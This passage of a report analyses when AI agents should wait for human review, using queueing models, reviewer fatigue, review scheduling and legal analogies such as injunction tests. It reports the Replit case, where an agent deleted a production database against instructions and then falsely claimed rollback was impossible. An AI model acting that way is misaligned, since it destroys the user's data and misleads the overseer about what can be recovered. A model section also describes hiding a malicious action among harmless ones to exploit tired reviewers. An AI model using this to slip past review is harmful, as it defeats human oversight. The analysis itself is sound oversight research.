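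The survey also describes how restoring the agent itself can lead it to repeat an action. If the company returns the purchasing agent to its state at 11:00, the agent's memory will no longer contain the 11:30 deposit. The agent may then pay again, and the bank will treat a newly written request as a new payment. To prevent this, the system has to keep its record of outside effects separate from the memory it restores, and give the agent the earlier result instead of repeating the payment.

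### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The case shows that an agent can be very wrong about what is recoverable, but it is not evidence about overturned verdicts, because no reviewer had approved the deletion.

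The agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post about this. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. The rollback feature also covers database changes, according to a description quoted in The Stack.

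If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding data that he could have restored. He told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer. An agent could also make the opposite mistake, wrongly promising a refund or a backup and persuading a reviewer to approve a risky step. Instead of relying on the agent, a company can check the system that holds the backups and restore a test copy before it needs a real one.

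Replit has since changed its product so that a published app gets its own database, separate from the one the developer uses while building (*Development and production*). This protects live data from mistakes during development but complicates recovery. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that the live database and the app's code are restored separately. To return both to the same moment, the owner has to restore the database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

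### Spending a check before it clears

Banks let customers use money from a check before confirming that the check is good. In Helland and Campbell's example, a brother-in-law's check bounces and the bank takes back the $100. Recovering the money is much harder when the customer has already sent it to somebody else.

In the US, Regulation CC (eCFR) limits how long a bank may make customers wait for money they deposit. If you deposit an ordinary $10,000 check from a local bank on a Monday, your bank must generally make $275 available on Tuesday and another $6,450 on Wednesday. These deadlines cover only the first $6,725 in checks deposited in a day, so the bank may hold the other $3,275 for longer. It may also hold more of the money if the account is less than 30 days old, if you have repeatedly overdrawn it, or if the bank has specific reasons to doubt the check.

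The regulation also permits a longer wait for the uses of the money that are hardest to reverse, as Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policies do for agents. For most of the $6,450, the bank may add a business day before you can withdraw it in cash, send it electronically or use it for any "other irrevocable commitment to pay". It must still provide $550 for these purposes on Wednesday.

None of these deadlines means the check is good. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warns that a bank can take weeks to discover a fake. In a common scam, a stranger sends a check for too much and asks the recipient to return the difference. The recipient sees the money in their account and wires the difference, and then the check bounces. According to the FTC's *Don't bank on that check* (2017), the recipient has to repay the bank even if the check seemed to clear.

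If you had wired $6,000 of the $10,000 by then and had no other money in the account, you would owe the bank $6,000 after it reversed the full credit. You could ask the wire company to reverse the transfer, but the FTC says a reversal is unlikely.

The bank can easily undo the credit because it controls the account and can make the customer, who trusted a provisional balance, cover the loss. Similarly, if the manufacturer's purchasing department acts on a provisional approval and sales promises a customer something based on the result, purchasing can withdraw its schedule in a minute and leave sales to apologize. An estimate of a reversal's consequences has to include those for the people who relied on the step, as well as for the department that took it.

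### The supplier's four actions

The table lists what the company can repair at 15:00 and what remains. The company could have improved two of these outcomes by agreeing refund terms before it paid the deposit and by sending the specification without the confidential parts.

| Action | Repair | Residue |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the purchase order | Roll back the draft, keeping any later edits by colleagues | None, if nobody outside has seen it |
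| Draw up the delivery schedule | Withdraw the schedule and warn everyone who read it | A customer still expects delivery in March |
| Pay the deposit | Request a refund from the supplier | Fees and days without the money, or the whole sum if the supplier refuses |
| Send the confidential specification | Ask the supplier to delete the file and confirm in writing | The supplier's engineers know what they have read, and copies may remain |

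## What waiting costs

If the manufacturer always waited for compliance, it would have no refund to request and no leaked specification, but every sound supplier would also wait six hours. That delay has four separate costs:

- The purchasing agent may stand idle. This costs little by itself, because a paused program uses almost no computing power.
- The result may lose value, as when the supplier sells its production capacity to someone else before the deposit arrives.
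- The facts may change during the review, so that compliance has to look again.
- Compliance has to spend attention on this supplier, which delays its work on all the others.

An agent waiting for approval loses more time when nobody is there to answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines harnesses, the programs that run agents and connect them to tools. Four of the five it tested wait for approval without any time limit. A harness can instead treat silence as a refusal, which lets the agent move on even though the person hasn't refused.

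*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. A permission request at 10:05 could have stopped it until morning.

### Why queues grow near capacity

Compliance may need only half an hour to examine a supplier, with the other five and a half hours spent in a queue. If one reviewer can complete m reviews an hour and a requests arrive in an average hour, the mean time from request to verdict is

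1/(m − a) hours.

If a reviewer can handle ten requests an hour and receives eight, each request takes 30 minutes on average, including the review itself. If requests rise by less than a fifth, to 9.5 an hour, the average becomes two hours.

This happens because a reviewer can't use quiet periods to review requests that haven't arrived yet. Suppose a reviewer who handles ten requests an hour has ten in the queue after a busy morning. If eight new requests arrive each hour, the backlog shrinks by two an hour and clears in about five hours. If 9.5 arrive each hour, clearing it takes about 20 hours.

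The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, independently and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that a single reviewer handles them in order without breaks, that review times vary widely around their average (they follow an exponential distribution), and that the queue has had time to settle. a must be smaller than m, or the backlog grows without limit. Real agents often send requests in bursts, for example when ten of them start work at 09:00, which breaks the first assumption and makes waits longer.

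Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for any pattern of review times:

average wait before the review starts = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The simple formula is the case where c = 1. The table gives the average time to a verdict for three reviewers who each average six minutes per review.

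| Requests an hour | Every review takes 6 minutes | Review times vary as in the simple formula | Nine in ten take 2 minutes, one in ten takes 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 minutes | 12 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 8 | 18 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| 9.5 | 1 hour 3 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours 51 minutes |

The last column probably best matches a compliance department, where most files are routine and a few take far longer. Sending those few to a separate specialist could shorten the wait for routine files more than asking everyone to work faster.

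By the simple formula, a compliance officer who needs half an hour per supplier and answers after six hours on average is busy about 92% of the time. If 18% fewer suppliers needed review, the average response time would drop to two hours.

In an example from *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for controlling agents while they run, the system refuses a purchase order of €50,000 or more if no manager responds within ten minutes. If the manager can review ten requests an hour and eight arrive, about 72% would still be unanswered after ten minutes. Refusing them protects the company's money, but at that load the system would turn away most sound orders.

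Besanson considers a review too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time in which the action can be undone without growing costs. That test fits actions that go ahead during the review. For an action on hold, the relevant limit is how long the opportunity to act lasts.

### Hurried reviews

Bartolucci and Vivo show why checking less to shorten a long queue can create more work for reviewers, because the errors they miss come back to them. Suppose a careful review takes six minutes and misses errors in 2% of cases, while a quick one takes three minutes and misses them in 10%. If each missed error later takes an hour to fix, the careful review takes an average of 7.2 minutes per case in total, and the quick one takes nine. At eight cases an hour, the careful reviewer can just keep up, but the quick one gets 72 minutes of work every hour and falls behind.

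In the paper's model, reviewers still have a reason to hurry because every minute spent on one case delays everyone waiting behind it. The paper derives this result mathematically and doesn't test it on real reviewers.

The software company that He and colleagues studied fits part of this account. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise, so the study found no clear sign of the extra repair work.

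A company can also limit its reviewers' hours and accept that some requests won't get a review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that when demand keeps growing under a fixed limit, the backlog stays bounded only if the company admits a steadily smaller share of that demand. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting. Above the maximum, the company has to slow the process down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

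### Nine times longer between interruptions

Claude Code used to ask its user before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this kept people from starting a large task and walking away. In auto mode, the automated check described earlier reviews these actions instead. Vorwerck reports that, across all Claude Code usage, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

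This production figure, from a very large number of sessions, shows that agents stop for people much less often, but not that they get nine times as much done. Suppose an agent used to work for two minutes between requests and now works for 18. If its user always answers within ten seconds, the agent spends about 7% more of its time working than before. If the user is in meetings and takes an hour to answer, it spends about seven times as much. The extra work may not be useful, since an agent can spend hours on the wrong approach.

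Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, a figure that comes closer to measuring output. As in Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, users chose the setting themselves. The number of changes is also a weak measure of their value, and both figures come from the company that sells the product.

Auto mode is weak evidence for letting agents act before a verdict, because the agent still waits for one, though a program delivers it faster than a person would. Some customers still have a person review certain steps. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

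### A model of tired reviewers

Waiting for a person at every step might seem the safest policy, whatever it costs in time. In June 2026, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, presented a model in which it isn't. A program called a guard scores the risk of each action from 0 to 100, lets the low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to some number of reviews, C. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%:

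reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, many chosen to be hard to judge. Eighty-three of the 125 actions needed approval or should have been blocked.

| Reviews before the reviewer tires (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to review |
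|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the guard sends fewer actions for review, some dangerous ones run unreviewed. But the reviewer is less tired when judging the rest, and up to a point this gain outweighs the harm from the unreviewed actions. An attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With C at 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval.

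No people took part in this study. The result follows from the assumed fatigue formula, as Turan acknowledges, so the percentages aren't estimates of real risk. The fall in detection among the paid testers described earlier supports the idea that reviewers get worse over a session, but those testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start. The model also includes no rest for the reviewer, so a company that rotates its reviewers could send more actions for review before safety began to fall.

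### Where to place three reviews

If a company can afford only a few reviews, it has to decide where in the task to put them. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, a paper from July 2026, consider an agent that works through T stages and a person who reviews the work after K of them. They look for the schedule that minimizes this loss:

J = E[Σ (wₜ − Zₜ)²] + Σ c(sₖ)

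The first sum adds up the squared differences between what the agent finally delivers at each stage, wₜ, and what the person wanted, Zₜ. E means the expected value. The second sum adds up the costs of the reviews, where sₖ is the stage after which review k takes place.

The two central assumptions of their main theorem are that the agent's expected error grows with the number of stages since the last review, and that a later review takes more effort because the person has to read everything produced so far. Under these assumptions, the gaps between reviews in the best schedule never get shorter as the task goes on. If that effort rises steeply enough with each stage, the best schedule puts all the reviews at the very beginning.

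For example, suppose a pipeline has ten stages and three reviews. The expected squared error grows by one unit per stage since the last review, a review removes a fifth of the error in the work it covers, and reading one stage takes one unit of effort. The middle columns of the table are calculated from these numbers, and the last column comes from a test in which Luo and Ding had an agent build ten web pages under each schedule.

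| Reviews after stages | Remaining error | Reading cost | Total loss | Web page quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 30.4 | 6 | 36.4 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 18.0 | 10 | 28.0 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 18.6 | 14 | 32.6 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 15.0 | 15 | 30.0 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 25.0 | 24 | 49.0 | 6.58 |

In this example, the schedule 1, 3, 6 has the lowest total loss. The almost evenly spaced schedule 2, 5, 8 leaves less error, and its total loss is higher only because the reviewer has to read more. The advantage of early reviews therefore depends on rereading. If the reviewer read only the new work each time, the best gaps would be nearly equal. The workflow in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* avoids rereading by reusing a completed review for as long as its evidence stays the same.

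The model also leaves out that an early mistake can spoil later stages. This is a separate reason to review early, and it is consistent with the early errors that Wang and colleagues found in failed runs.

Language models were both the reviewer and the judge in these tests. The difference between 7.74 and 7.56 is too small to mean much. In a second test, on summaries of earlier research for 40 scientific papers, all five schedules scored between 4.86 and 5.06, compared with 3.93 without review. The results are better evidence for having some reviews, and not leaving them all until late, than for any exact spacing. The theorem also concerns the quality of a draft that the agent can still revise. If the purchasing agent pays a deposit at stage 9, reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 don't replace a check just before the payment.

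### Choosing the cases that need a person

The number of reviews a company needs also depends on how well its agent identifies its own doubtful answers. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *READY or Not* with 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence level. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician, and the rest would stand.

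Each system's threshold was chosen on half of the cases and tested on the other half. To pass, a system and its reviewers together had to be right at least 76% of the time, with a statistical margin for chance.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to a clinician | Lowest clinician success rate that would still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |

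The two systems are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more reviews because its confidence predicts its mistakes less well. When reviewers are near capacity, those extra reviews cause much longer delays. If 100 cases arrive in an eight-hour day and a clinician can review 40, the simple queue formula gives an average of ten working hours per review with GPT-5.4 and about 46 minutes with Sonnet 5.

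No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of the reviews would end in a correct answer. The comparison at a single target is also rough, because many systems output only a few confidence levels and can't be set to send exactly the right number of cases. Qwen 3.7 Plus had a better confidence signal than MiniMax M3 and equal accuracy in the first half, yet it sent 61.9% of cases to review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax.

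### How to wait less

People who favor waiting can use the same queue calculation to support their case. If a little extra load causes most of the delay, a small improvement can remove most of it. At 9.5 requests an hour, a reviewer who speeds up from 10 reviews an hour to 12 cuts the average time from two hours to 24 minutes.

A reviewer can save time by batching, or handling several requests together. The agent framework LangChain can batch all the tool calls in one turn of the model for review, as *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes. If finding the file and remembering the case take two of the six minutes in each review, a batch of four related requests would take 18 minutes instead of 24. This helps a busy reviewer, but with only two requests an hour, the first would wait an average of 90 minutes for the other three.

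Better evidence can make reviews both faster and more accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares approval screens for agents' requests. Showing reviewers the relevant history accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe approvals. Adding a summary of the action's consequences was associated with a further reduction and with faster decisions, but the uncertainty was wide. Reviewers who had the summary also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who had only the history. The study didn't test incorrect summaries, and one that sounded confident could mislead a hurried reviewer.

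A company can also have people review a plan instead of each step. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks for approval this way and lets users comment on the plan. Suppose the eight requests an hour come from two tasks with four steps each. Each step waits 30 minutes on average, so each task loses two hours. If the reviewer instead spends 15 minutes on each task's plan, the average time to a verdict is still 30 minutes, but each task waits only once. Users also reject plans much more often than single requests, so they seem to take plans more seriously. But an approved plan can become outdated before its last step, and the agent may depart from it.

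Finally, the agent can ask earlier and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who answers at most one question at a time. Early questions reduce waiting, but each one can delay a more urgent question from another agent. More independent work can lead an agent to ask sooner, which adds to the person's load. An agent can reduce that load by withdrawing a question once it finds the answer itself. The purchasing agent could send compliance the supplier's name the day before it needs a verdict, and withdraw the request if it chooses another supplier overnight.

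## A rule for deciding which steps should wait

The hospitals, software companies and test environments described so far indicate what the manufacturer needs to estimate, but not its own overturn rate or repair costs. With five estimates, the manufacturer can compare the cost of waiting for a final verdict with the expected cost of acting before one.

- q is the overturn rate.
- T is the review delay in hours.
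- w is the cost of each hour of waiting.
- L is the initial loss if the final verdict reverses the approval after the agent has acted. It includes both repair and residue.
- d is the loss that each hour of dependent work adds to L.

If the agent waits, the company loses wT whatever the verdict. If the agent acts, the company loses nothing when the approval stands and L + dT when it doesn't, so the average loss is q(L + dT). Waiting is cheaper when

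wT < q(L + dT).

After a rejection, the company has to start again with another supplier, so it loses the T hours whether or not the agent waited. The lost progress therefore counts toward d, along with the effort of cleaning up dependent work.

### The order and the schedule

The supplier figures in this section are invented. For the purchase order and delivery schedule, let q = 4%, T = 6, w = $10, L = $200 and d = $120. Waiting costs 6 × $10 = $60. Acting costs 0.04 × ($200 + 6 × $120) = $36.80 on average, so the agent should act. One supplier in 25 will cause a $920 cleanup, but the time saved on the others is worth more. The estimate of q can be fairly rough, because acting stays cheaper until q reaches 6.5%.

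Waiting costs $10 an hour. Acting carries an initial expected loss of $8 (4% of L), plus $4.80 (4% of $120) for each hour of dependent work. With these numbers, waiting is cheaper for delays under about 1.5 hours, and acting is cheaper for longer ones.

T should be the time left when the agent is ready to take the step. If the agent finished the order at 14:00 and compliance was due to answer at 15:00, waiting would cost $10 and acting would cost $12.80.

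At q = 10%, each hour of dependent work adds $12 to the expected loss. This is more than the cost of waiting an hour, so waiting is cheaper however long the delay is. Waiting six hours costs $60, compared with $92 for acting.

### The deposit and the specification

Suppose the company has a 70% chance of recovering its whole $20,000 deposit and otherwise loses it all, so the average loss after a rejection is $6,000. Suppose also that disclosing the specification to a rejected supplier costs $50,000, and that further hours add little to either loss.

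| Action | Average loss after a rejection | Expected cost of acting at q = 4% | Cost of waiting six hours | Overturn rate above which waiting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and schedule | $920 | $36.80 | $60 | 6.5% |
| Deposit | $6,000 | $240 | $60 | 1% |
| Specification | $50,000 | $2,000 | $60 | 0.12% |

The deposit and the specification should both wait. The case for waiting is even stronger on the agent's actual timetable. The agent isn't ready to pay the deposit until 11:30 or to send the specification until 13:30, so waiting until 15:00 costs $35 for the deposit and $15 for the specification.

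All these actions rely on the same approval and have the same overturn rate, so a company that sets one policy for everything done under an approval will get some of them wrong.

The cost of waiting can also differ between actions. Suppose the production slot is worth $3,000 to the manufacturer, and delaying the deposit creates a 10% chance that the supplier will sell the slot to someone else. Waiting would then add an expected cost of $300, and the agent should pay the deposit unless the supplier will reserve the slot for a smaller sum.

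### Whether to buy another check

The company could also lower q before it decides. Suppose a $5 automated search finds half of the suppliers that compliance would reject and never flags a sound one. For the order and schedule, the search would cut the average cost from $36.80 to $24.60, including the search itself and the $60 wait for each flagged supplier. For the specification, the search would be useless, because the expected cost of acting would still be about $1,000 and the agent would wait whatever the search found.

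*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to facts that an agent remembers from earlier sessions. The agent should check a remembered fact only if some possible result would change what it does next. In the paper's example, the agent can use a 60-day-old shipping address unchecked to send routine documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

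*When Should AI Agents Ask?* uses a similar comparison for an agent that can look for an answer itself while a person is busy. The agent should keep searching as long as one more search costs less than its expected benefit. That benefit is the chance of finding the answer multiplied by the combined savings from avoiding the person's fee and the expected wait.

### When damage spreads faster and faster

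The inequality assumes that each hour of dependent work adds the same loss. In practice, the later hours may do more damage. By the afternoon, several departments may be using the delivery schedule, and their own plans may have readers. One way to include this is to add a term that grows with the square of the delay:

loss after a rejection = L + dT + gT².

The table uses g = $10 and keeps the other figures for the order and schedule.

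| Review delay | Waiting | Acting, steady spread | Acting, accelerating spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $10 | $12.80 | $13.20 |
| 6 hours | $60 | $36.80 | $51.20 |
| 12 hours | $120 | $65.60 | $123.20 |
| 24 hours | $240 | $123.20 | $353.60 |

With steady spread, acting is better than waiting whenever the delay exceeds 1.5 hours. With accelerating spread, acting is better only for delays between about 1.8 and 11 hours, so a policy of acting that works for same-day reviews could be worse than waiting when a review takes a weekend.

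The agent can also start work and pause partway through the review. After t hours of dependent work, one more hour adds about q(d + 2gt) to the expected loss. With these figures, that added loss reaches $10, the cost of waiting an hour, after 6.5 hours. If the agent pauses then, a 24-hour review costs $231 on average, which is only slightly less than waiting from the start but much less than letting the agent work for the full 24 hours.

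*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a related model for what share of an agent's actions should run without review. If errors don't spread, the best share is all or none, depending on whether an unreviewed action does more expected harm than a review costs. If errors spread through other unreviewed actions, the best share can lie in between. In the paper's example, the harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. That result depends on the assumed rate of spread, which a company would have to measure for itself.

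### The price of working ahead

An agent that works in a private copy while the pipeline holds back its outside effects avoids most of L and d, but has costs of its own. Let s be the cost of setting up the copy, v the hourly cost of colleagues not being able to use the results yet, and u the extra hourly loss if compliance rejects the supplier. The average cost is

s + vT + quT.

For the order and schedule, suppose s = $4, v = $3 and u = $12, with u made up of $5 of wasted computing and $7 of lost progress not already counted in v. Working ahead during a six-hour review then costs $24.88, compared with $36.80 for acting and $60 for waiting. At q = 10%, the cost of working ahead rises only to $29.20, because a rejection destroys so little. Working ahead is therefore a good choice when the company is unsure of q.

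At q = 4%, it stops being the cheapest option if v rises above about $5, which could happen if the factory's planners need the schedule in the morning. For the deposit and the specification, the agent can do all the preparation and hold only the last step.

The setup overhead can matter for short tasks. Chen and colleagues found that in tests of Cordon, the system with a private workspace and an outbox, checks and records took 22 to 23% of running time, excluding the wait for approvals. That would be a nuisance in a 30-second task, but an agent facing a six-hour review has time for it.

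Frequent rejections also increase the amount of discarded work. In SpecAgent, a large model reviews a small model's drafts. In their cost model for the system, Wang and colleagues assume that the large model accepts each step with the same probability, independently of the others. With six-step drafts, the small model drafts about 1.3 steps for every step the system keeps at 90% acceptance, and about 2.5 at 60%.

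### Judge Posner's formula

American judges face a similar choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that usually stops another party from doing something until the trial. The judge has to decide quickly on incomplete evidence, and the trial may show that the decision was wrong.

In the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), a maker of surgical staplers had declared its distributor's contract terminated. A lower court ordered the company to honor the contract until the trial. Judge Posner wrote that a court should choose the course that minimizes the cost of being mistaken. It should grant the injunction if

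P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd,

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the injunction, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the court grants it.

If compliance is the plaintiff asking to stop the purchasing agent, P is the overturn rate and Hd is the cost of delay. Posner's formula counts the delay only when it was unnecessary, so the lost progress must be subtracted from d, which falls from $120 to $110. For the order and schedule, the left side is then 0.04 × $860 = $34.40 and the right side is 0.96 × $60 = $57.60. The right side is larger, so the agent should go ahead. The advantage of doing so is $23.20, the same as before, because the two rules differ only in where they count the lost time.

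Posner's formula counts only irreparable harm, because a court can compensate for other losses at the end of the trial. The manufacturer, though, usually has to pay for its own repairs, so it should count repair costs as well as the residue.

Posner wrote in the opinion that the formula "is not offered as a new legal standard". He meant it as a short statement of the factors that courts already considered. Even so, a law article, *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, called his attempt to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice". The objection is weaker when a company is comparing its own delays and refund costs than when the numbers stand for other people's rights or safety.

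### The stricter test for irreparable harm

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it might injure whales and dolphins. The Court required anyone seeking a preliminary injunction to establish that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the injunction is in the public interest. It held that the lower courts had been too lenient in requiring only a "possibility" of irreparable harm.

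According to *A Mild Winter* (2013), the Court relied on general principles in its earlier environmental cases and first endorsed the four-part test in *Winter*.

Under a strict reading of the test, the purchasing agent could send the specification. Compliance is unlikely to reject the supplier at a 4% overturn rate, so the case for a hold would fail the first requirement however large the possible loss. Posner's formula would support the hold, because the expected loss of $2,000 (4% of $50,000) is far more than the cost of waiting.

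The Court had reasons for this caution that don't apply to a new supplier. It regards an injunction as an extraordinary remedy, so whoever wants to stop an activity has to justify stopping it. The Navy had also trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury to a marine mammal. The Court decided against the environmental groups mainly because it gave great weight to realistic naval training, and it didn't rule on whether they were likely to win.

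For irreversible steps, a pipeline's designer should shift the burden of proof, requiring whoever wants to act before the final verdict to show that serious harm is unlikely.

### Software that starts the next step early

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, proposes a similar test for starting a step before the previous one has finished. The system guesses the earlier step's result and calculates

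EV = P × V − (1 − P) × C.

EV is the expected value of starting early, P is the chance that the guess is good enough, V is the value of the time saved, and C is the cost of the computing wasted if the guess isn't good enough. In one of Fareed's examples, a correct guess saves five seconds, worth 5 cents, and a wrong one wastes 1.65 cents. With P at 73%, EV is about 3.2 cents.

The system starts only if the expected value (EV) is at least (1 − α) × C, where α is a setting from 0 to 1 that lets the user trade cost against speed. If P falls to 40%, EV drops to about 1 cent. The system would still start for a user who cares only about speed (α = 1) or who chooses the balanced setting of 0.5. It would wait for a user who cares only about cost (α = 0), because EV would have to reach 1.65 cents.

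At α = 1, the test is the same as Posner's formula. Lower settings make the agent extremely cautious when C is large. For the order and schedule, C is $860, so the balanced setting would require an EV of $430. The EV is only $23.20, so the agent would wait. But Fareed designed the test for wasted computing, not for repairs to a company's plans.

Fareed also applies the formula only if a step has no side effects, if repeating it leads to the same final state, or if the system can hold its effects back. Other steps, such as immediately sending an email or charging a card, must wait "regardless of EV", because rerunning them can't undo their effects. The published tests of the method are simulations, so they check its arithmetic but don't measure savings in a real company.

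Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, tested something closer to acting on a provisional verdict. Their system continues with a step's actual output while a verifier checks it in the background. If the verifier's version differs too much, the system discards the dependent work and reruns it. The expected waste is

(1 − match rate) × cost of the later steps already run and checked,

where the match rate is how often the verifier leaves the output essentially unchanged. On instruction, coding and math tasks, most match rates were above 60 to 80%, which still allows for overturn rates of 20 to 40%. Running ahead nevertheless reduced the average time to a fully checked result by 22% on a set of instruction-following tasks, 31% on math and 49% on coding.

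The manufacturer should wait at overturn rates that high. Sherlock can run ahead because a rejection wastes only computing.

### When the overturn rate is unknown or uneven

A new pipeline has no record of q, and a few good results don't justify a low estimate. If compliance has upheld all of the first 20 approvals, the true overturn rate could plausibly be as high as 14% (the upper 95% limit). A sensible default is to use that upper limit in the inequality and keep waiting, or work ahead in a private copy, until the limit falls below the break-even rate.

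For the order and schedule, that would take 45 approvals without a reversal. The deposit would need about 300 and the specification about 2,500. These figures assume that the reversal rate is steady and the verdicts are independent. Few companies approve 2,500 new suppliers, so most will never have enough evidence to send the specification early. Fareed suggests a similar trial period of at least 100 trials for each link between steps, during which the system runs the early steps but discards their results.

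Using separate rejection rates for different kinds of supplier can save money. Suppose compliance rejects 1% of suppliers in familiar industries and 31% of the others. If nine in ten suppliers are in familiar industries, the overall rate is 4%. Acting on every order without waiting costs an average of $36.80, while waiting only on orders from suppliers in unfamiliar industries reduces the average to $14.28.

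If the company has few records for one kind of supplier or step, it should treat the rate for that kind as unknown. It should also start again when something important changes. Fareed's method goes back to trial runs for 24 hours after any agent gets a new model, and it automatically becomes more cautious when the success rate falls sharply.

Past rates are a poor guide if somebody is trying to exploit the first reviewer. A fraudulent supplier can study which applications the reviewer approves and copy them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) includes exposure to adversaries among its five criteria for how far to automate an action. The others are the severity of harm, reversibility, urgency, and whether an independent check exists. If outsiders control the evidence behind an approval, the pipeline should by default hold every payment and disclosure until the final verdict.

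### When many approvals fail together

Suppose ten purchases depend on the same outdated sanctions list, and each has a q = 4% chance of being reversed. The expected number of reversals is 0.4 whether or not the errors are independent. But the chance that all ten are reversed is 4% if the errors always occur together, and almost zero if they are independent.

If the losses simply add up, the average loss doesn't change. In practice, ten failures at once may be more than ten times as bad, because the same few people have to request every refund while the dependent work keeps spreading. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found a related problem in teams of agents that have to anticipate one another's behavior. Accurate agents provided much less backup for one another than they would have if their errors had been independent.

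The company should treat steps whose approvals share a reviewer, model or source of evidence as one large step, and apply the inequality to their combined loss. It should also limit how much it has at stake before the first final verdict arrives. For example, the agent could proceed with one of the ten suppliers and wait for compliance's answer before starting on the others.

### When the loss is too large to average

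Suppose an action has a one-in-250,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss that would bankrupt the company. The expected loss is $40, so under the inequality the agent would act if waiting costs $60. If agents take 25,000 such actions a year, the company has nearly a 10% chance of going bankrupt each year.

A limit on the probability of severe loss prevents this. Wang, Wang and colleagues built a program that lets an agent act only if the expected loss is below a set limit and no greater than the loss from declining. The chance of a loss above that limit must also be below a separate cap. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) likewise combines expected benefit with a cap on the probability of severe loss. The manufacturer should set its cap for all its agents together over a year, because small risks from individual actions add up.

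Wang and colleagues tested their program three times on each of 640 simulated cases, many of which had outdated facts or unreliable checks. A policy of checking every fact still approved harmful actions in 24% of cases. Their program approved no harmful actions, but it let only 44% of proposed actions go ahead.

Their analysis also shows that waiting for a check isn't always enough. Suppose 4% of the first approvals are wrong, and compliance judges both good and bad suppliers correctly 90% of the time. About 0.46% of the suppliers that compliance approves are still bad. If giving up on a supplier costs $1,000, compliance approval justifies going ahead only when the potential loss is below about $217,000. Above that, the agent should not wait for the review, but drop the plan or make it safer, for example by removing the confidential parts of the specification.

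### When the later verdict is no better

The inequality counts every reversal as a loss from acting early. That is correct for repair costs, because the manufacturer has to cancel the order even if compliance is wrong to reject the supplier. But the harm from dealing with a bad supplier occurs only if the supplier is bad. If compliance is no better than the first reviewer at spotting bad suppliers, waiting saves the manufacturer some repair costs but does little to protect it from that harm.

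Ro and colleagues found that some verifiers made a step up to 53 times as expensive. They also found that higher spending didn't always improve accuracy and that excessive checking sometimes reduced it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring how far a checker's errors depend on those of the system it checks.

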